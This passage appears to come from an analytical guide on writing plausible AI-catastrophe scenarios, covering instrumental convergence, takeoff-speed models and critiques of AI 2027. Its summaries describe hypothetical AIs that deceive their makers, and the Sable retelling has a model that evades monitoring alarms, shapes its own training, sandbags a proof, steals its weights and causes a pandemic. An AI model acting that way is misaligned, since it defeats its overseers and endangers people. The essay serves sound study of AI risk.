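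Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, could still support Müller and Cannon's argument, but Häggström points out that it would do so only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truth and would then be compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he won't give it a probability of zero. Bostrom adds that a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

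Even if all three claims hold, people might not survive. Suppose the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains probably produce much less pleasure than the same matter could if arranged differently, so a perfectly moral machine would replace them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered giving such a machine almost the entire accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for people. An author who relies on the machine's good character to save everyone therefore has to say what good character requires.

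### Instrumental convergence

The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that AI doomsayers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart is not the same as wanting something, he writes, so why would a robot want to depose its masters? This is in effect the orthogonality thesis. But Pinker leaves out that power might still be useful to a machine that doesn't desire it for its own sake.

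Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". A system that seeks a goal will try to model its own workings and improve itself, because a better system is more likely to reach the goal. Bostrom accepted the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that one has to resist. He remarked that people don't have a drive to file tax returns, yet most file them because it keeps them out of trouble.

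His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some things would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- staying in existence, because an agent that is still around can keep working towards its goal
- keeping its present goal, because a future self with another goal would work towards something else
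- better reasoning and more information
- better technology
- more resources

Acquiring resources is the goal that matters most to the paperclip story. Bostrom argues that even a machine without rivals or social ambitions would keep seeking them, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. He adds that a single self-copying space probe could start the settlement of much of the universe, so even resources of slight value would be worth the effort.

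The critics' strongest point is that something can be useful for a goal and still not be worth pursuing. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that showing power would help an agent does not show that the agent would seek enough of it to ruin humanity. Bostrom concedes part of this. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever, and an agent may not gain from seeking more power if it lacks technology that makes this easy or faces equally strong competitors. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

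The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how wide a range of goals would lead a machine to take over the world. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* reports his example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Taking over the world first would only delay the milk. The paper objects that after delivering the milk, the machine might convert the Earth into computers to make sure that it really had delivered it. The suggested fix is a deadline. If the order is for milk within ten minutes, the machine has no reason to act after that, because nothing it does then can affect the result. But a very capable machine might still do something drastic before the ten minutes are up.

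A goal that repeats may be safer. Suppose a machine has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, and after thousands of recounts there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has miscounted. Seizing the Earth's resources might reduce that chance further, but it also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking people to destroy the factory, and with it next year's paperclips. The expected loss is far larger than the expected gain, so the machine doesn't seize the resources. These numbers are invented, but any numbers with this large a gap would give the same result. If the machine were strong enough to make resistance hopeless, this reason for restraint would disappear. Bostrom says much the same about machines that cooperate because cooperation serves their goals. He writes that such a machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" in a situation where destroying humanity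 served its goal better.

Instrumental convergence is therefore a conditional claim. It is strongest for a machine that is far more powerful than everyone else, has a goal with no limit or deadline, and places no value on what its plans destroy. The paperclip maximizer has all three features by assumption.

### Whether trained models maximise anything

Developers train a modern language model to predict human writing and then adjust its behaviour, without writing a goal into it. It isn't obvious that the result maximises anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, and are psychologically far more complex than the single-minded machines in these thought experiments. If he is right, the third premise of the paperclip argument fails for such systems, even if the first is true.

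Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would treat people just as one that wanted only paperclips would. This is right if none of the hundred goals concerns people. But if the machine cared even moderately that people live well, it could provide for all eight billion with a minute share of the matter in the solar system and use nearly all the rest for paperclips. The outcome therefore depends on what the goals are. This gives Amodei's point some force, since a model trained on human writing seems more likely to acquire some concern for people than a mind drawn at random from Bostrom's graph. It is uncertain whether that concern would survive further training and much greater ability.

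Not all defenders of these stories claim that real systems will be tidy maximizers. *What I mean by alignment*, an essay on how to aim a machine at a goal at all, expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" that sorts itself out over time in unpredictable ways. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would come to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, a single scale on which it can rank every outcome. A common argument for this kind of tidiness is that inconsistent agents lose money. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 on tickets that are certain to return exactly one dollar.

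But Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, has little reason to remove every inconsistency, and doing so takes effort it could spend on something else. The pressure towards a single consistent goal may therefore be weak, and an author who needs a maximizer has to explain how an inconsistent system became one.

### Five kinds of goal

An author can choose among several kinds of goal, and the electricity grid shows what difference the choice makes.

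If the machine has a *single simple goal*, such as reducing blackouts, the reader can check every step, and the author can show exactly why harmless-sounding words lead to disaster. This makes a simple goal the best choice for refuting a general principle. But nobody trains machines like this, so the story is easy to dismiss as a prediction. Multicore and colleagues explain that paperclips were chosen as the example because nobody was likely to build a machine with that goal and because paperclips carry so little emotion. People would have a better reason to build a machine to cure cancer, which it could in theory do by vaporising everyone who might get the disease, but readers may then start thinking about cancer instead of machines.

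A *mixture of drives* is closer to how people behave and to what critics expect of trained models. The grid system might want few blackouts, low costs and satisfied customers. Any one of these drives may protect people. Satisfying customers, for example, requires keeping them alive. The scenario's author has to show why none of the drives in the mixture protects people, and vague talk of "strange, alien goals" doesn't show this. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence's preferences will be complicated and practically impossible to foresee, but *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* points out that some of those preferences might then be incompatible with plundering the planet.

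The origin of *reward-seeking* is easy to explain, because developers train systems by rewarding them, and a system could come to want the reward itself. If the ministry scores the grid system on a monthly blackout report, the system can most easily get a perfect score by falsifying the report, which doesn't require killing anyone. An extinction story needs the system to care about its score indefinitely, so that officials who might one day correct the figures become a threat. A system that cares only about this month's score has a deadline, like the machine with ten minutes to fetch the milk, and gains nothing by preventing later corrections.

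If the goal comes from *a human's malicious order*, the scenario doesn't have to explain how a machine would form such a goal itself, because the machine only has to obey. Pinker finds such stories far-fetched. His "Dr. Evil" would need a thirst for pointless mass murder, a genius for technology and a team of accomplices with perfect secrecy, loyalty and competence, and the plot would have to survive detection, betrayal and bad luck. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions gives a small result. But a sufficiently capable AI could remove several of them by supplying the genius and replacing the accomplices. In the grid story, a single engineer with the right password might be enough. It is still hard to explain why somebody would want *everyone* dead, and how that person got hold of a system that would obey.

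Finally, the scenario may have *no unified goal*. One system buys the electricity, another schedules repairs and a third handles complaints. Each does well by its own measure, while the engineers gradually lose track of why whole districts lose power. Christiano's essay on slow loss of control works partly in this way. Such a story doesn't depend on any claim about maximizers, so the objection from trained language models doesn't apply. But the author can no longer rely on instrumental convergence, because no agent has a plan that requires people to be out of the way. The author has to give each harm its own cause, and much more would have to go wrong for power cuts to lead to the death of every human being.

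Reward-seeking or a mixture of drives is usually the best choice for a story meant to be plausible. Both take more work than the goal of making paperclips, but the extra work goes into the premises that critics dispute.

### The principle that paperclips refute

The paperclip maximizer is meant as a counterexample to the principle that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have sensible goals. It works only if the Moral Realism Tall Order is false, because a defender of the principle who accepts the Tall Order's three claims will deny that such a machine is possible. Anyone who does not accept all three should give up the principle, along with the idea that making a machine intelligent enough will make it safe.

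*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly criticizes writers who show only this much and then treat intelligence and motivation as almost unrelated in practice. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* tries to narrow the gap by arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. But that doesn't establish which goals companies will probably get when they train a model on human writing and reward it for being helpful. The paperclip case gives no evidence that such training produces goals indifferent to people, that the resulting system would pursue them without limit, or that it would keep them as it grew more capable. Judging those claims requires knowing how training works and what models do in laboratory tests.

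The case also does not show that good goals are easy to install. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom warns that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible but hard to build. He applies this to arbitrary goals as well as goals that respect human beings.

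## Deciding how fast machine ability grows

However bad its goal, a machine can't kill everyone while its engineers can catch it and switch it off. It has to become more capable than they are, and the scenario's author has to decide how long that takes. Suppose the system that runs the electricity grid needs thirty years to get from the level of a good engineer to far beyond any human. While it is weak, it will probably try something harmful and fail, the newspapers will report it, and the ministry will change the rules. By the end, a dozen other companies will sell systems about as good. If the same growth takes a weekend, nobody outside the control room hears of it until Monday, when it may be too late to correct anything.

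In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading group's summaries, notes that the speed affects which responses are feasible. Governments can negotiate a treaty during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people can use only what they prepared beforehand.

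Speed also affects whether one system can get ahead of all the others. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, divide the scenario into five steps: people build an AI that can improve itself, it takes off, it becomes a superintelligence, it gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to dominate the world completely), and it uses that lead to cause a catastrophe. Even after takeoff, other AIs might still prevent the fourth step. They have a better chance if they are nearly as strong, which is more likely if takeoff lasts thirty years than if it lasts a weekend.

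### Good's argument, premise by premise

The classic argument for a fast takeoff is Good's, about the machine that designs better machines. In the passage that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces, he wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Written out, the argument needs four premises:

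1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. Such a machine can design a better one.
3. Each better machine is also a better designer, by enough to keep the improvements from shrinking away.
4. Designing, building and testing each new machine takes little time.

The second premise may not follow from the first, even though people designed the first machine and a better designer could improve on their work. Good only required the machine to surpass any one person, "however clever", whereas thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system. A machine that is better than each of them may not be better than all of them working together, unless it can run in many copies.

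The word "unquestionably" is too strong because of the last two premises. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and successive redesigns add 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. There is always a better machine to design, yet ability never reaches 3. Yudkowsky, who argues for a fast takeoff, treats the size of such gains, which he calls returns on "cognitive reinvestment", as an open problem. The fourth premise is doubtful because thinking is only part of research. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought, and a reader of the reading group's summary points out that two women can't produce a baby in four and a half months.

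### One equation, three endings

Bostrom expressed the question as a relation between three quantities:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". At first the effort comes from people. The "crossover" is the point after which most of it comes from the system itself, and *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far off that point can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, staff who spend 0.5% of their working time searching save only 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

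Suppose a machine is past the crossover and does all the work on itself. Its ability *I* starts at 1 and at first grows by 0.1 a month. Effort equals ability and resistance *R* starts at 1, so d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 × *I*/*R*, with time *t* in months. How *I* grows from there depends on how *R* changes.

If resistance stays the same, ability grows like money at compound interest and reaches about 11 after 24 months. If resistance rises with the square of ability, each gain makes the next one slower, and ability reaches only about 2.4 in the same period. If resistance halves whenever ability doubles, the scenario produces a runaway, with ability becoming infinite at month 10.

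| Resistance | Ability after *t* months | Month 6 | Month 24 | Ability reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (*R* = 1) | e^(0.1*t*) | 1.8 | 11 | in month 23 |
| Rising (*R* = *I*²) | √(1 + 0.2*t*) | 1.5 | 2.4 | after 41 years |
| Falling (*R* = 1/*I*) | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | 2.5 | none | in month 9 |

The curve also determines whether a rival can keep up. Suppose a second company starts an identical machine three months after the first. With steady resistance, the leader is always about 35% ahead. With rising resistance, the lead shrinks to about 6% by month 24 and hardly matters. With falling resistance, the leader has four times the rival's ability at month 9 and, less than a month later, 31 times the rival's ability.

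On the first day, all three machines have the same ability and improve at the same rate. The author chose the ending by choosing how resistance changes, so a story in which a machine rapidly outpaces everyone is no evidence that a real one would. The usual mistake is to choose a curve to suit the plot and then cite the plot as a reason to worry about fast takeoff.

One weakness of the equation, raised by a commenter in the reading group's discussion, is that it divides effort by resistance, although Bostrom's argument requires only that progress rise with effort and fall with resistance. It is also unclear what an ability of 11 would mean. The number could stand for the speed of research, so that at 11 a year's work at the old pace takes just under five weeks. *AI 2027* measures progress in much this way.

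### The research multiplier in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define a multiplier on research speed. If a company makes as much progress on its software in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without, the multiplier is 5. They then estimate the multiplier at four milestones, along with the time that human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next:

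- A *superhuman coder* does the work of the best human programmer, only faster and in many copies. The multiplier is 5, and people would need about 4 years to reach the next milestone.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for the whole of AI research. The multiplier is 25, and the next step would take people 19 years.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human one. The multiplier is 250, and the last step would take people 95 years.
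- *Superintelligence* is the last milestone, with a multiplier of 2,000.

People would thus need 118 years in all, which the model compresses into about one. For example, 19 years of research would take about nine months at a constant 25 times normal speed. In the model it takes only four months, because the multiplier rises towards 250 during that time.

The first multiplier is only 5 because research involves more than coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If coding takes up 80% of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 4.8 times faster.

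Most of these numbers are judgements, as the forecast acknowledges, and their ranges are very wide. For the last step, the 80% range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which is wide enough to include all three endings in the table above.

### What the critics found

The takeoff model begins when the superhuman coder arrives, and a separate model, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when that will be. A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this second model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One method in the model uses a "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes. The forecasters gave roughly 40% of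 their probability to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The doubling times then add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

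titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to the same data. Both matched the past closely, but by 2030 one of them reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the past could not decide between them. Running the model's speed-up formula backwards from 2025 gave another odd result. By titotal's calculation it implied that AI research had become 66% faster since 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the benefit of AI tools at 3–30%.

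*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be a fair answer to the complaint about 2022, but it doesn't defend a curve that reaches infinity on schedule regardless of the data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendlier response to titotal, reports that its author had already given that curve a probability of about zero because it looked suspicious.

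Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and accepted some of the criticisms. In December 2025 the group behind the scenario replaced both models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. The group also admitted that it had assumed, without noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, which leads to a runaway. In the new one, if only "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) improves, each doubling typically takes 20% longer than the last, though doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. Within eight months, the group's central estimate had moved from runaway to slowdown.

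AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the forecasts forward again, by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accounted for the time needed to train a new model before better software brings any benefit, which lowered the estimated likelihood of very fast takeoffs.

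### How much AI research AI now does

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

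Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers little weight because people had replied to informal polls without much thought. Even if every employee had become 12 times as productive, the company might have advanced only twice as fast, for the same reason that coding 100 times faster gives a multiplier of 5. METR also heard that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

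Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the cuts make checking harder. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details would show others how to go faster. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

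Still, the result was higher than many specialists had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

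AI is already speeding up AI research, so Good's feedback loop exists at least in a weak form that still involves people. But a group that studies takeoff full time has changed its central forecast by years, more than once, in about a year and a half. An author who needs a takeoff lasting about a year can therefore defend it as plausible, but not as the expected result of a calculation.

### When ideas get harder to find

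David Thorstad objects to the intelligence explosion on the ground that research has diminishing returns. People make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort yields less and less, or in Bostrom's terms, resistance rises. This seems to matter a great deal, since correcting the neglect of diminishing returns was one of the changes that pushed back the dates in the December 2025 model.

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, because effort may rise faster than resistance. A more capable machine can choose better experiments, run in more copies and earn money for more chips. If resistance rises in proportion to ability, and effort in proportion to the cube of ability, then the rate of improvement is 0.1 × *I*³/*I* = 0.1 × *I*², and ability becomes infinite at month 10, as it did when resistance was falling. Thorstad's objection therefore works against an author who ignores resistance,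 but not against one who gives a reason for effort to rise faster than resistance.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that the contest is already over. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good. He also argued that annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The second argument is weak because scores on such a test cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. METR's findings have made much of the first argument out of date. El Louadi reported no sign of acceleration, but a year later there was one. He is still right that no system has repeatedly redesigned itself without people.

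The index behind METR's figure is Anthropic's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. AI Futures Project treats Epoch's index as logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective computing power adds the same number of points, so compound growth appears as a straight line. If that treatment is right, a line that becomes twice as steep shows growth faster than compound, which the runaway curve requires. A single batch of good ideas could also produce one year of such growth. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion.

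### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these curves rest on the assumption that ability can be meaningfully plotted as a single number. Steven Pinker rejects this assumption. In an open letter, he criticised doomsday scenarios for treating intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an omniscient machine. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

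The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, replied in October 2026. His simplest point was that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent still. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Alexander cited studies that found a similar general factor in rats and non-human primates. He also cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming.

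Alexander then turned to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't one quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and Alexander concludes that words like "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

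He is right about this, and an author may say that a machine far exceeds people at nearly everything without first defining a unit of intelligence. But the general factor doesn't answer Pinker's other point, that a machine that can learn some things only by experiment has to wait for the results, however clever it is. Some experiments in biology take months. This limits how fast ability can grow, even if it sets no ceiling. The limit is most a problem for stories in which a machine invents new physics or a new plague over a weekend, without a laboratory.

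### Fast machines in slow organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its abilities improve. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

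AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier description of AI as a "normal technology". It predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. METR's report gives some support to the first prediction, but it doesn't cover how long hospitals take to change their procedures.

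The two sides are partly talking about different things, how fast the best machine's abilities grow and how fast the world comes to depend on it. A scenario needs to specify both. If people have to hand over the economy before anything terrible can happen, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, organisations that are slow to adopt machines delay the disaster and leave time to notice it. They offer much less protection against a machine like Sable, which acts in secret and doesn't wait to be widely adopted.

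Slow adoption can also give people less warning. Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, so the public was judging progress by weaker systems. Similarly, the grid system might far surpass every engineer in the country within a few months of research, while the ministry was still reviewing bids.

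## Deciding how people lose control and what they do about it

The speed of takeoff limits how much time people have to respond, but a scenario's author still has to decide what people do with that time. Many authors make this decision without stating it. Most published scenarios follow one of three plots. In the first, a single system takes control from people who want to keep it. In the second, many systems come to run the world in ways that nobody wanted. In the third, people hand over power gradually because each step makes them richer or saves them trouble.

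### One system takes over

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as before, summarises the standard plot, which Bostrom's 2014 book outlines in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. Next, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping if it has to. Finally, it acts openly. By then it may have what Bostrom calls superpowers, for example in economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so by definition people can do little about a machine that has all of them.

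Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, goes through similar phases in a different order. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic leaves Sable, its new model, running overnight on 200,000 chips. Sable is assigned mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. It reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and during the night its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms, designed around earlier models, don't go off. It realises that it could achieve more without Galvanic's constraints. Because Galvanic will train it further on its answers, Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training builds them into every later copy. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract too much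 attention.

Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to cooperate, and Sable steals the file containing the model so that it can run where nobody is watching. It would like to make itself more intelligent, but it has the same alignment problem as its makers, because further training might change its goals and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. So for months it relies on more ordinary methods, such as earning and stealing money, recruiting human helpers and sabotaging rival projects.

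Sable cannot reach some military laboratories, which might build a competitor. It responds by causing a pandemic that people can fight only with its help. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead, and companies are so short of workers that resistance to automation disappears. Three years after its first night, Sable learns to redesign itself and no longer needs people.

In Bostrom's outline the machine becomes superintelligent before it moves against humanity, whereas Sable has largely won by the time it becomes superintelligent. Sable's story gives critics more to examine, because it includes three years in which people could in principle have stopped the machine. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have gone straight from the first night to superintelligence,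 but they thought readers would find that less plausible.

AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and made Sable more like current models. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that in the video Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, changes meant to show that the plot may not need a major technical breakthrough. But engineers can read reasoning that is in words, so an author who borrows this version needs a different reason for the alarms to fail.

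The website also answers two opposite complaints about Galvanic. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says the company takes precautions so that readers won't attribute Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* concedes that the carelessness of Galvanic and everyone else is "one of the weakest points in the story". A sufficiently worried company would have shut Sable down at the first warning signs, tried a few other plans and then given up. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the plot by arguing that real companies are more careless than Galvanic, and that if Galvanic had been careful, somebody else would have made a mistake later. The second argument is better, but it is no longer about one company, and it assumes that somebody will always carry on and that nobody will stop them.

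### Many systems drift

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control, which he expects to interact. He thinks failure probably won't take the form of a single malicious machine.

One scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works best on things people can easily measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help him work out whether he *should*. As machine learning improves, society therefore gets much better at reducing reported crime, for example, than at preventing crime. People notice this at first and choose better measures. Eventually, though, the police keep complaints down by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens, and investors who try to do good with their profits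 are surrounded by advisers who only make them think they are succeeding. Correcting the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they leave that to machines as well, which again pursue something measurable. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The other way people lose control is through systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to get it. If engineers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. Such systems remain useful and harmless as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. Once people couldn't, the systems gain more by preparing for the aftermath of such a failure than by behaving well. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail, the disruption puts others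 in situations they were never trained for, and the failures spread. The systems needn't conspire, because the same change in circumstances affects them all. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Engineers change models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. That would make the sudden collapse less likely, but the slow decline could still happen because it requires only bad measures.

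The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario without scheming in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that manages staff better than human managers do, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until this "production web" can operate without outside inputs. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that regulators find no harm to consumers, and so no grounds to act under competition law. By the time people are certain that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't shut them down.

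Critch tells the story three times. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in the last the banks automate and regulators demand better reports. All three end the same way, as one would expect if the mechanism doesn't depend on who does what. Critch compares it to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads, even if one of them wanders off for a while.

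The story doesn't explain what happens to a firm whose software really serves its shareholders. That firm could be fully automated, trade in the same network and be just as efficient, then spend its profits on things its shareholders want, such as clean drinking water. If this doesn't make it less competitive, nothing would drive it out of business. Critch's plot therefore works only if nobody can build such software, or if serving people puts a firm at a real disadvantage.

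### People hand over power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that could happen even if every AI did as it was told. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because a community that ruined itself by following one couldn't go on spreading it.

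AI could remove these needs one after another. Companies replace staff to keep up with their competitors, and young people have less reason to train for jobs that machines will soon do. The government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits, as some states depend on oil, and can ignore its citizens. Machines replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so people who judged by their pay would feel reassured until quite late.

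Using one institution to make up for the failure of another may not help. For example, if the government shares out the profits from AI, everyone can meet their basic needs, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call the result relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if they struggle to meet even basic needs. A scenario that ends in extinction has to get from relative to absolute disempowerment.

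*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, says that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. This would make resistance harder to organise, because the people who gain from the machines would be their colleagues and neighbours.

The scenario in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also unfolds slowly, but its institutions break down instead of running smoothly without people. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked news has made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals use internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors to break into homes. Civilisation could survive any one of these problems. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three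 continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and people did recover from the pandemic.

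### What each plot requires

| Plot | Machines | Institutions | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system takes over | One system can deceive its makers, and its copies share a goal | A company releases it despite warning signs, and no rival or government catches it in time | People accept its help and don't see that it is causing the harm |
| Many systems drift | They do most work better than people, but pursue bad measures or seek influence | Firms that keep people in charge lose business, and regulators can't follow what the others are doing | People enjoy the cheap goods and can't agree on what is wrong |
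| People hand over power | They can replace people in almost every role, even if they are all obedient | Governments and companies stop needing people, or become too fragile to recover | People don't organise while they can still strike, vote or refuse orders |

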